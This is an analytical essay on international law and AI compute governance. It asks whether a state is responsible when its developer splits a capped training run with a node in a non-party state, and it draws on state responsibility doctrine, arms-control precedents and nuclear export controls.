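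The Commission's commentary supports this reading. It confines Article 17 to conduct that breaches an obligation of the directed state. It also explains the limits on accomplice liability partly by the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. Even Article 18, on coercion, requires an act that would have been wrongful if the coerced state had committed it freely.

Article 17 requires the directed state to commit a wrong, although one sentence of the commentary, read alone, would nearly decide the case against P. That sentence, reprinted with later decisions in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, bases the article on the idea that a state must not use another state for acts that are forbidden to itself. The Commission wrote it to explain why the directing state must have accepted the obligation too.

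The charge must therefore rest on what P did or failed to do. The ICJ will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the lawfulness of an absent state's conduct, a principle it applied in the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954. But a claim that P broke its own promise requires no finding against N, so N's absence should not block it.

### P's duty to restrain its developer

A state can be responsible in connection with private conduct that is not its own. The Commission gives the example of private persons seizing an embassy. The host government is not responsible for their acts, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect or recover the embassy. In *Corfu Channel*, another state had laid the mines in Albanian waters, and Albania's breach was its failure to warn British ships. Similarly, P could be responsible in connection with the FLOP in N, even if they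 are not acts of P, if they are part of what P had a duty to prevent.

Two cases suggest that such a duty can extend to events abroad. In *Soering* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach the European Convention by extraditing a man to the United States, a non-party, where he was likely to suffer inhuman treatment. Britain would be responsible for its decision to send him, even though the treatment would happen elsewhere.

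The Bosnian case is more useful because private developers, unlike extradition officials, are not organs of the state. The International Court of Justice found that the Srebrenica genocide was not attributable to Serbia, but held that Serbia had still breached its duty to prevent it, even though the killings took place in Bosnia. Serbia had to use all means reasonably available, and its influence over the perpetrators affected how much it had to do. The court said it was not stating a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. P's case would depend on the wording of the compute agreement, but P's legal authority over a company at home is much more direct than Serbia's influence over forces in another country.

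Duties of prevention usually require a state to make its best efforts, not to guarantee a result. P would need a law requiring developers to report all the compute in a run, a competent regulator, and penalties large enough to deter violations. If the regulator learned of the split run, it could order the developer to stop exchanging updates with N, or switch off the node in P. It could not send officers into N's data centre. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the ICJ's predecessor held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but it left states broad freedom to make rules about conduct abroad.

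P could not defend itself by saying that its regulator had no power over foreign computing. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) bars a party from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If the regulator lacks that power, P has to grant it.

A better defence is that P did not know. If the developer deceived a competent regulator, P may have made its best efforts even though the run exceeded the cap. This defence is most plausible in the rental variant, where the developer buys no chips and sets up no company in N, so a bill for cloud services may be the only trace. Negotiators could remove the defence by writing a duty of result into the agreement, which would put P in breach whenever a developer under its authority exceeded the cap.

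### The whole run or only P's share?

Suppose instead that P knew about the whole run and did nothing. It would argue that it had nothing to prevent, because only the 9 × 10^23 FLOP on its own territory counted. P cannot be responsible for 60% of a breach, because if only its share counts, it has complied.

The first argument for counting the whole run rests on the treaty's wording and purpose. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a tribunal interprets a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. In ordinary usage this is a single run, because neither node alone produces anything the developer wants. Counting the whole run also fits the treaty's purpose, since states that cap training compute want to prevent certain models from existing, and this model is no less capable because N hosted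 some of the chips.

Article 26 adds that parties must perform a treaty in good faith. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that good faith requires parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. A way of counting compute that let a developer add any amount by placing it abroad would fail that standard.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) partly concerned material that British agencies received from foreign intelligence services. The European Court of Human Rights mentioned Article 17 as relevant if Britain had directed or controlled the foreign government, but did not need to rely on it because the Court could examine Britain's own requests and its receipt of the material. The Court reasoned that the Convention would protect nobody if parties could avoid their obligations by asking non-parties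 to intercept communications for them. This is probably the closest judicial reasoning to the case of P and N, but human rights courts read their treaties generously, and a tribunal might be more cautious with an arms-control agreement.

The argument for the whole run also draws on Article 15, which covers a breach made up of acts that may each be lawful alone. The Commission limits the article to obligations defined by an aggregate, such as the prohibitions of genocide and apartheid. A compute cap is a much more literal aggregate, because no single operation violates it on its own. At the steady speeds assumed in the example, the two nodes together reach 10^24 FLOP at the end of day 60, when P's node has performed 6 × 10^23 and N's 4 × 10^23. The next operation exceeds the cap. Under Article 15, the breach then extends back to the first day, so P could not defend the first two-thirds of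 the run as lawful.

Planning the run or building the node would not normally be a breach. In the Danube case, the ICJ found that Czechoslovakia committed the breach when it diverted the river, not while it was building the works to do so. A treaty could forbid the preparations separately.

The date P joined could also matter. A series under Article 15 includes only acts after the obligation took effect for the state. If P joined when 30 days of the run were complete, the remaining 60 days would add exactly 10^24 FLOP, which is at the cap but not above it. The agreement would need a rule for runs already in progress when a state joins.

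However, Article 15 applies only if the acts in the series are attributable to the state. They are if P's agency is the developer and operates both nodes. In the private variants, an accuser who adds N's FLOP to P's under Article 15 assumes that the work in N is attributable to P, which is the point in dispute. The duty to restrain avoids this difficulty because it requires P to prevent a run above the cap, and that run can include work done by others in other countries. Under Article 14, the breach of such a duty begins when the run exceeds the cap, which is again just after day 60.

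P's lawyers would probably start their reply with territory. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless a different intention appears. This prevents a party from leaving out a province or an island, but the article contains no rule allowing a state to do abroad what it has promised not to do. P could present the article as a presumption that treaty duties end at the border, but that would read too much into it. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that the duties to prevent and not to commit genocide had no territorial limit on their face and applied wherever a state acted or was able to act.

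P would do better to argue from consent. States have only the treaty obligations they accept, and the judges in *Lotus* remarked that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. P could argue from this that a tribunal should give an unclear text the reading that burdens the state least. Courts have given this restrictive approach to interpretation limited weight. In the *Wimbledon* case (1923), the ICJ's predecessor refused to apply it where it would contradict a treaty's plain terms. In 2009, the ICJ declined to presume that limits on sovereignty should be read narrowly, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation rights on a river.

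The argument from consent is more persuasive when P can tie it to the agreement's text or negotiations. If the delegates discussed a clause on foreign nodes and dropped it, or wrote "within its jurisdiction" into the cap, their silence about compute elsewhere would look deliberate. Good faith could not then extend the cap to that compute, because the ICJ held in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith does not by itself create obligations.

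Counting the compute in N's data centres imposes nothing on N, though P might also object on N's behalf that N never agreed to the count. The limit applies to P and its developer, and P can regulate its own companies' activities abroad even if N has not joined the agreement. N would have a serious complaint only if P or another party tried to enforce the cap on N's territory.

If the agreement caps "a training run" or "a model" without mentioning place, the argument that P is responsible for the whole run is clearly stronger. If it caps compute on each party's territory, that argument fails, however obvious the evasion. Some arms treaties have express clauses on work abroad, and a similar clause in a compute agreement would make much of this legal argument unnecessary.

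### A verdict for each variant

These verdicts assume a cap on the whole run, with no territorial limit, and both duties described earlier. They are predictions of what an impartial tribunal would decide if the facts were clear.

| Variant | Is the work in N an act of P? | Does P answer for the whole run? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes, under Article 4 | Yes, because P took part in the run and permitted the rest of it | High |
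| Company | Only if P ordered or effectively controlled the run, or later adopted it | Yes, if P knew or should have known and failed to act | Fairly high |
| Subsidiary | Only on the same conditions, with a further link from the subsidiary to its parent | Yes, if the parent in P really conducts the run | Moderate |
| Rental | Only if P ordered or effectively controlled the developer's run, or later adopted it | Yes, if P knew or should have known and failed to act | Fairly high on the law, lower on proof of knowledge |

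The subsidiary variant ranks below the rental variant because the subsidiary might design and start the run itself. P could then argue that it had restrained the parent as far as it could. P could not argue this where a cloud firm only rents out the machines.

In the private variants, P's responsibility depends heavily on its duty to restrain the developer. If the agreement only forbade large runs by states, P would be responsible for the developer's run only if it had ordered, controlled or adopted it. A government that wanted the model could then fund and encourage the developer without ordering the run.

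### Two parties behind one run

Suppose another party, Q, joins P in the run with its own node and developer. P's node and Q's node each perform 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the node in N performs the remaining 6 × 10^23, and the two developers direct the run together. The compute on each party's territory is now less than half the cap.

Article 47 of the United Nations text provides that when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each of them. P could not defend itself by arguing that it was only half to blame. The injured state may not recover more than its total loss, and P may have a claim against Q for part of what it pays. Nauru relied on the underlying principle when it sued Australia alone over phosphate mining on Nauru, although Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered the territory jointly. The ICJ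 allowed the case to proceed in 1992, and Nauru and Australia settled the following year.

The accuser can rely on Article 47 only after showing that each state is responsible for the same act. This is simple if P and Q create a joint agency, because the Commission attributes a joint organ's conduct to both states. If the developers are two private companies, each state is responsible for failing to restrain its own. The better view is that both developers conducted the whole run, since they jointly decided on a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and neither planned a smaller one. P would object that its developer conducted only part of the run.

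If Q's government merely supplied P's agency with chips for the run, Article 16 could apply, because Q has accepted the same cap. Q would be responsible for its assistance if it knew what the chips were for and intended to help P exceed the cap. P would be responsible for the run.

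## What happened when states moved limited arms work beyond a treaty's reach?

Two cases of states moving restricted military work out of a treaty's reach are well documented. In the 1920s, Germany trained crews and tested weapons in the Soviet Union, which had never joined the treaty that disarmed Germany. In 1989 and 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles out of the area that a new European arms treaty was about to cover. Both times, the other parties had to decide what to do about weapons their inspectors could not reach. Several arms treaties contain clauses against such moves, and some of those clauses would cover P's run if negotiators rewrote them for compute.

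### German bases in the Soviet Union

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and took away most of Germany's capacity to make modern weapons, including tanks, submarines and poison gas. Inspectors from an Inter-Allied Control Commission supervised the disarmament inside Germany. Soviet Russia was in a civil war and was not invited to the peace conference, so it was in the same position as N.

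*The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, by the historian Ian Ona Johnson, describes how Hans von Seeckt, head of the German army, set out to move banned industries to Russia, where Allied inspectors could not follow. In 1921 the army set up a secret office, Special Group Russia, to find German firms willing to work there and help them negotiate. From March 1922 it put its own money into some projects, including an aircraft works outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara.

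The army then began to run its own bases. In 1925 the Germans leased an airfield at Lipetsk, and hundreds of pilots, observers and mechanics went there over the next three years. The Germans started with Fokker biplanes but soon contracted six of their country's seven remaining aircraft makers for prototypes to test there.

In August 1926 the German and Soviet armies agreed on a joint poison gas programme. German chemists travelled to a site on the edge of Moscow under cover of an agricultural products company and tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Some test runs were too inaccurate for a site so close to the capital, so the armies planned a larger site in the Saratov region, code-named Tomka. A tank school called Kama followed a year after the gas agreement. It taught more than 200 German and Soviet students to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles, and Krupp, Rheinmetall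 and Daimler sent people there to work on new designs.

The Soviet Union received technology in return. Its air force had access to everything at Lipetsk and trained its own men there, and its tank designers copied a Krupp suspension and German gun sights from Kama. N might want something similar from P's developer, such as a copy of the finished model.

The navy worked through a private company. According to RealClearHistory's *Here's How U-Boats, Crews Were Prepped for Action* (2022), three German shipyards provided the capital for a design firm known as IVS, which opened in 1922 with its head office in The Hague. In 1925 the naval ministry put money into IVS, and Turkey ordered two submarines. The army's bases resemble the agency variant of the P and N example, while IVS is much closer to the subsidiary variant because it was a foreign company with German owners, in a country that Versailles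 did not bind.

### What Versailles forbade and what the Allies did

Whether this work broke the treaty depends on the article, because some bans applied to German territory and others to the German state. Article 191 forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", and Article 171 forbade making tanks and poison gas there or importing them. Read literally, these articles allowed a Dutch firm to design a submarine for Turkey and German soldiers to drive a tank that never left Russia.

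Article 198 had no such limit. It prohibited Germany's armed forces from including any air force, and a flying school run by the army is hard to reconcile with that, wherever the airfield is. Article 179 barred Germany from sending military missions to any foreign country and required it to stop its nationals from going abroad to train foreign forces. That covered both the German instructors who taught Soviet students at Kama and the former air force officers whom Seeckt sent in 1924 to help reorganise the Red Army's flight schools.

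Whether Germany broke the treaty at Tomka is less clear, because the gas was outside Germany. But Article 160 limited the German army to keeping order at home and controlling the frontiers, and a gas range in Saratov served neither purpose. So Germany was probably in breach at all three bases, mainly because of what its soldiers did there and much less because of where the weapons were. Germany had a good defence in the treaty's text only for the submarine office.

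On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported secret shipments of munitions from Russia to the German army. The scandal brought down the German government. In Johnson's account, the Allies did effectively nothing in response. The Control Commission left Germany in January 1927 at Britain's request, and stated in its final report that Germany had never fully disarmed. Britain had come to see Germany as a potential partner, while France still saw it as a future enemy, and they could not agree to enforce the treaty together.

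The German and Soviet armies paused their cooperation after this scandal and more revelations in early 1928, then expanded it with the approval of Stalin and Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. The German army had begun the work with only occasional government supervision, but by then ministers had accepted it. Cooperation peaked in 1931, when hundreds of people worked at the three bases and thousands of German engineers and scientists worked elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Most of the bases closed after Hitler took power in 1933 and felt confident enough to train and test at home.

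Johnson credits this work with much of the speed of German rearmament. The claim is persuasive for designs and training, since the work gave Germany dozens of aircraft prototypes, new tanks and officers who knew how to use them. The size of the later army was due more to conscription and spending at home.

Replacing the words "in Germany" with tighter wording on tanks and submarines would probably not have changed much in 1927, because the Allies also did nothing about the articles that Germany had clearly broken. Better wording helps only if the other parties are willing to act on a breach.

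### Soviet equipment beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited how many tanks, artillery pieces, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. The limits were designed to cover only that area, so a Soviet tank in Siberia did not count toward them.

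The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces that Soviet forces had moved beyond the Urals between January 1989 and the treaty's signing. Of these 57,300 items, about 20,800 went to military units in the east and 29,500 into storage. The army used the other 7,000, all of them artillery pieces, for replacement and repair.

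This was lawful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, part of an official American history of the treaty's inspections, explains that no state had yet signed the treaty when the equipment moved. The move was not entirely secret either, since the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent the figures to the American secretary of state, James Baker, on 13 October 1990. Even so, no other state had taken equipment out of the area, and some observers suspected an attempt to get round the treaty. The Federation also reproduces the Soviet explanation that the transfers had emptied many specialised units of treaty-limited equipment. As a result, the number of Soviet units open to inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

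American officials first thought the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, another chapter of the same history, the dispute faded in January 1991, when American intelligence reduced its estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000. The transfers beyond the Urals explained most of the gap.

A second dispute, over equipment that had stayed inside the treaty area, was much more serious. The Soviet high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and given more tanks and guns to a new coastal defence force. It also classed 1,701 armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment. Soviet negotiators then argued that none of this equipment counted towards the treaty's limits. The defence minister,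 Dmitry Yazov, told the Americans that the naval units might belong in a future treaty on naval forces.

The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet position. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, in the Federation of American Scientists collection, found no basis for it in the treaty's text or negotiating record. A paper from the Senate's ratification debate, in the same collection, called the Soviet data "false". On 14 February 1991 Baker announced that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate for ratification.

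The deadlock ended after Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff to Washington in May. On 14 June 1991, in Vienna, the Soviet Union accepted legally binding limits in its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), and the other 21 states accepted them in identical replies. Neither side had to give up its reading of the treaty. The naval infantry and coastal defence units could keep their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to make equal reductions elsewhere so that its total stayed within the treaty's limits.

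| Soviet equipment | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | How the other signatories saw it | Outcome in June 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved beyond the Urals before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | Lawful, though some suspected evasion | Not counted; a pledge to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 vehicles and 7,000 guns |
| Naval infantry and coastal defence | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 | A serious breach | Offset in full by reductions elsewhere |
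| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Part of the same breach | Capped at this number, but outside the treaty's limits |

The Soviet Union could meet part of its required reductions by converting 753 of the armoured vehicles instead of scrapping them. It only had to remove the seats on one side of each vehicle and weld in ammunition racks, which turned it into a similar-looking model that the treaty did not limit.

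The American commentary considers Section VI of the Soviet statement in many ways the most important. Under that section, all equipment of the limited types on land in the treaty area counts toward the limits "irrespective of assignment", unless a specific exemption applies. This prevented the Soviet Union from creating another exempt force by renaming an army unit. A compute agreement could use similar wording to stop P from exempting a cluster by transferring it to P's weather service.

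The pledge about equipment beyond the Urals was weaker. It covered 14,500 items, about a quarter of those moved, and was politically rather than legally binding. The treaty's documents used "shall" for legal duties and "will" for political ones, and this pledge used "will". Other states had no right to inspect the destruction and could only look for "sufficient visible evidence" from above. The Soviet Union did promise not to store the equipment in complete sets for military units. Such sets would have been easier to bring back quickly.

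Russia inherited the pledge and had until the end of 1995 to fulfil it. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other states that the work was too expensive to finish on time. In May 1996 they accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia would provide documentary evidence, and experts would visit to see the vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open.

The other signatories won much larger concessions over the equipment inside the treaty area, because they had a strong argument from the text and could refuse to ratify until the Soviet Union gave way. For the equipment beyond the Urals, they had only suspicion and political pressure. If a compute agreement counted only the FLOP on each party's territory, chips that P shipped to N before signing would fall outside it, like the tanks in Siberia. The other parties could ask P for a gesture, but they couldn't demand that those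 chips be counted.

They would also have less reason to accept one. A tank beyond the Urals posed little threat to Western Europe until someone brought it back by rail, which would take time and might be visible to satellites. Computation in N improves the model straight away, and the developer in P can download the result. The Soviet Union could also make promises about its own territory, whereas P cannot promise access to a data centre in N.

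### Clauses about place

A treaty can stop states from moving limited weapons abroad by banning their deployment there. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Article IX barred both countries from deploying such systems "or their components" (interceptor missiles, launchers and radars) outside their national territory. Neither country could therefore put such a radar in an allied state and argue that a radar alone was not a defence system.

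That wording would be useful for a split run. If a compute agreement barred a party from placing any component of a covered run abroad, P could not defend itself by arguing that the node in N was below the cap on its own.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, had a similar ban. Article IV prohibited basing the limited arms outside national territory, but it let submarines visit foreign ports and let bombers stay abroad temporarily if the owner notified the other side. A clause on compute would need exceptions too, since a developer in P might have good reasons to finish part of an approved run abroad after a power failure at home.

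Both treaties dealt with government-owned weapons. A ban on deployment abroad, if applied to P, would clearly cover a node that P's agency owns, but it would cover the company's node only if negotiators extended it to private owners. In the rental variant, P and its developer have placed no hardware in N.

Another approach is to widen the area in which a state must enforce the rule. In the *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article I requires each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out such explosions at any place under its "jurisdiction or control". The words "or control" matter for a base on foreign soil, where the host may have jurisdiction while another state is in charge. If Scher and colleagues' rule on declaring chip clusters included those words, P would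 have to declare its agency's node in N. P's government probably doesn't control a private company's data centre, and certainly doesn't control a cloud firm's.

### Clauses about taking part

The second paragraph of Article I of the *Limited Test Ban Treaty* requires each party to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned nuclear explosion anywhere. France and China did not join and went on to test in the atmosphere. The treaty did not bind them, but a party that helped with one of those tests would have violated it.

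In a compute agreement, such a ban would make P's own part in the run a breach, even if P is not legally N's accomplice. But the duty falls on the state. P's agency would be participating if it trained part of a model in N, whereas a private developer is not a party to the treaty, so P would breach the ban only if it caused or encouraged the developer's run, for example by paying for it. If P merely did nothing to stop the run, an accuser would have to rely on the duty to prevent, which in this treaty applies only to places under P's jurisdiction or control. Those include the developer's office and the node in P, but P could argue that a run at two sites did not take place at either of them alone. That question did not have to be settled for nuclear tests because each explosion happens in one place.

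The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, deals with private conduct directly. Article I bars parties from ever developing, producing or using chemical weapons, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone, in any way, to do what the Convention forbids parties to do. "Anyone" covers companies and states that have not joined. Germany's gas work at Tomka would have plainly breached this article, even though the gas never entered Germany.

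Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies from carrying out the banned activities on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction. A party must also not permit those activities in any place under its control. It must extend its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, but this last duty covers only natural persons, not companies.

Article VII would work well in the company and rental variants, because the developer is a legal person conducting the run from P's territory. P would have to prohibit the run wherever the chips were. The article would work less well if a subsidiary conducted the run itself, because the duty concerning nationals does not apply to companies. P would still have to make the run a crime for any of its own citizens on the subsidiary's staff. A developer could respond by hiring only people from N, though it might struggle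 to find enough engineers.

### Clauses about transfer

Some treaties restrict what a party may supply to other countries. The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the warships of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. In Article XVIII, each power agreed not to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship so that it could join a foreign navy. Without this article, a government with more battleships than the treaty allowed could have lent some to a friendly country.

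Under Article XV, a shipyard in one of the five countries could build warships for a non-party only within the treaty's limits on size and armament. Article XVI also required the yard's government to tell the other four powers when the contract was signed and when the keel was laid. The equivalent compute rules would apply to data centres in P working for a developer in N. This is the reverse of the present problem, but a compute agreement would need a rule for it too.

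Article V of the same treaty is closer to P's case. It banned any capital ship above 35,000 tons that was "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" one of the five powers. The limit applied to the whole ship, so splitting construction between two countries would not have reduced the tonnage. The word "for" extended the ban to ships ordered from foreign yards. If Versailles had used this wording for submarines, Germany could not have had one built in the Netherlands for its own navy. The Dutch office might still have fallen outside the ban, because its two boats were for Turkey and the German navy gained practice in designing them. Similarly, a run that a cloud firm in N officially carried out for a local customer could still teach P's developer a great deal.

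Article IX of the ABM Treaty also prohibited transferring the limited systems or their components to other states. In an agreed statement, the two governments specified that the ban included blueprints and technical descriptions specially prepared for building them. This is relevant to training because P's developer has to send its code and the current version of the model to N before the node there can do any work. A clause that covered only chips would not cover that transfer, particularly in the rental variant, where N's cloud firm may have bought its hardware from a third country years earlier.

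### Clauses about circumvention

The broadest clause is in SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. In Article XII, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it, each party promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Training part of a model in N to stay below the cap is clearly circumvention through another state.

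It is difficult to decide what else the clause covers. A joint draft from November 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had a separate article on non-transfer after the one on non-circumvention. The final treaty has no general ban on transfers, and the United States told its NATO allies that Article XII would not affect existing patterns of cooperation with them. The Soviet Union might have regarded some of that cooperation as the kind of circumvention the clause was meant to prevent.

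P could make a similar argument. Its developer might have chosen N because the grid there had spare capacity, and firms in both countries might have shared data centres for years. To most people, "circumvent" suggests an intention to avoid a rule, and the developer could deny that intention. A tribunal might infer it if several runs each had a home portion just under the cap, as P's did at 90%, but one run would be weak evidence. The clause also binds only the state, so it would not cover a private developer's own scheme unless P had used the developer to avoid the cap or had knowingly let it do so.

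There is also little evidence of how the clause would have worked in practice. In January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay debate on SALT II because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Each government said it would comply as long as the other did, according to another account at the Federation of American Scientists.

### Which clauses would cover the node in N?

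In the table, we assume that negotiators copied each clause into a compute agreement that caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, and changed only the subject from weapons to training runs.

| Clause | Agency | Company | Subsidiary | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place: no deployment abroad (ABM Treaty IX, New START IV) | Yes | Only if it extends to private owners | Only if it extends to foreign subsidiaries | No |
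| Place: jurisdiction or control (Test Ban Treaty I.1) | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Participation by the state (Test Ban Treaty I.2) | Yes | If P caused or encouraged the run | If P caused or encouraged the run | If P caused or encouraged the run |
| Participation, with duties over private persons (Chemical Weapons Convention I and VII) | Yes | Yes | Yes if the parent takes part; otherwise only P's nationals on the staff | Yes |
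| Transfer (Washington XVIII, ABM Treaty IX) | No, because P keeps the chips | No, unless it covers code and models | Possibly, if the chips came from P | No, unless it covers code and models |
| Circumvention (SALT II XII) | If P meant to avoid the cap | If P used the developer to avoid the cap | If P used the developer to avoid the cap | If P used the developer to avoid the cap |

The chemical weapons wording works best because it applies to the people who direct the work, largely regardless of the equipment. Ownership of the node hardly affects its result, though it determines the results in most of the other rows.

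Still, P's case differs from those of chemical weapons and nuclear tests in a way that favours P. Those treaties ban every chemical weapon and every atmospheric explosion, so any help with either is help with something forbidden. A compute agreement with a cap would allow most training, so whether P's developer has taken part in a forbidden run depends on the run's total compute, which somebody has to add up. A supplier who sees only one node could honestly believe the run was within the limit.

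Detection is a bigger problem. The ABM Treaty relied on each side's own observation, mainly by satellite, and Article XII prohibited interfering with it or deliberately hiding things from it. This was reasonable for launch sites and large radars, which take years to build and stay where they are. Under the Test Ban Treaty (FCDO, 1964), an underground explosion is a violation if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state responsible, which other countries can measure for themselves.

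A training run sends no debris across the border, and N's node is probably too small for satellites to pick out. In the rental variant, P's developer needs only an account with a cloud firm, and the node might be in an ordinary data centre that was there before the run and serves other customers afterwards. The run is over in 90 days. Germany's bases in Russia operated for more than a year before newspapers exposed the collaboration, even though they needed airfields, shooting ranges and hundreds of staff.

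## How did nuclear suppliers restrict exports to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Inspectors have no right to enter the node in N, so the parties to a compute agreement might try to keep chips from reaching N. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do this through a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. They cite as one precedent Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the 1968 agreement meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They list it as an embargo, under which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to provide nuclear material or the equipment to make it.

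Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits every party from making nuclear sales unless international inspectors can check the nuclear material involved. Scher and colleagues quote the prohibition without this condition, although their notes on chip monitoring describe nuclear inspections correctly. In 1992, suppliers adopted a much stricter rule outside the treaty, but they have since made one large exception to it and failed to prevent another.

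### What Article III.2 allows

The treaty defines the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other country is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state, including India and Pakistan, which tested later and never joined the treaty.

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are checks by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under Article III.1, in the text published by the IAEA, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". "Control" here describes the activity, whereas in the Limited Test Ban Treaty it describes the place. The difference would matter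 if P's agency rented machines in N for its own training run, because P would control the run but not the data centre.

Under Article III.2 of the treaty, each party promises not to supply certain goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless the nuclear material involved is under the safeguards that the article requires. The rule covers uranium and thorium ("source" material), plutonium and enriched uranium ("special fissionable" material), and equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

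A buyer that is a party to the treaty meets the condition automatically because its safeguards already cover everything. A non-party must first reach an agreement with the IAEA covering the material concerned, which in a reactor sale means the fuel that goes into the reactor and the plutonium that forms inside it. The Zangger Committee (2000), a group of supplier states, explained in a paper for a treaty conference that this condition is important because a non-party may have no other non-proliferation obligations.

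### The uninspected reactor next door

Suppose a state outside the treaty imports a reactor and builds an identical one itself. Article III.2 requires inspections of the imported reactor, but inspectors have no right to enter the domestic one, where the state can make plutonium for bombs. If the state joined the treaty, inspectors would check both. For a time, then, a state outside the treaty could buy the same reactor as a member and face lighter inspection.

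Importing uranium could even help the weapons programme. Suppose the state has one inspected reactor and one uninspected reactor, each needing 100 tonnes of uranium a year, and mines 100 tonnes a year itself. With only its own uranium, it can run one reactor. If a supplier sells it 100 tonnes a year for the inspected reactor, it can use all its own uranium in the uninspected one to make plutonium for weapons, while all the imported uranium stays in peaceful use, as Article III.2 requires.

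### The trigger list

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so suppliers could interpret the phrase differently, and a strict supplier could lose contracts to a lenient one. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a common interpretation and on terms of sale that would keep competition fair. Some of these states had not yet joined the treaty.

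The Zangger Committee set out its terms in two memoranda, which the IAEA published in September 1974 as information circular INFCIRC/209. One covers nuclear material, and the other covers equipment, such as reactors and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel. Suppliers call this the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

The committee still applies three conditions to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. They appear in its March 2026 working paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026):

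- The buyer must not divert the supplied material to nuclear explosives, or any material that the receiving facility produces, processes or uses.
- The IAEA must safeguard this material and the supplied equipment.
- The buyer must not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards on them.

Under these conditions, a supplier that sells one important component for a reactor can require inspection of all the plutonium that reactor produces. But the conditions do not cover a separate reactor that the buyer built without imports, so plutonium produced there could still go uninspected.

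### From the item to the whole state

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to tighten the terms of supply, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the test as proof that states could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Because the group did not require members to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could include France, a major exporter that did not join the treaty until 1992.

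The Nuclear Suppliers Group had fifteen members when it agreed its first guidelines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) reproduces similar letters about nuclear exports that eight governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, sent the agency on 11 January 1978. The guidelines required safeguards only on what the supplier had provided and what the buyer made with it. The group then did little until 1991.

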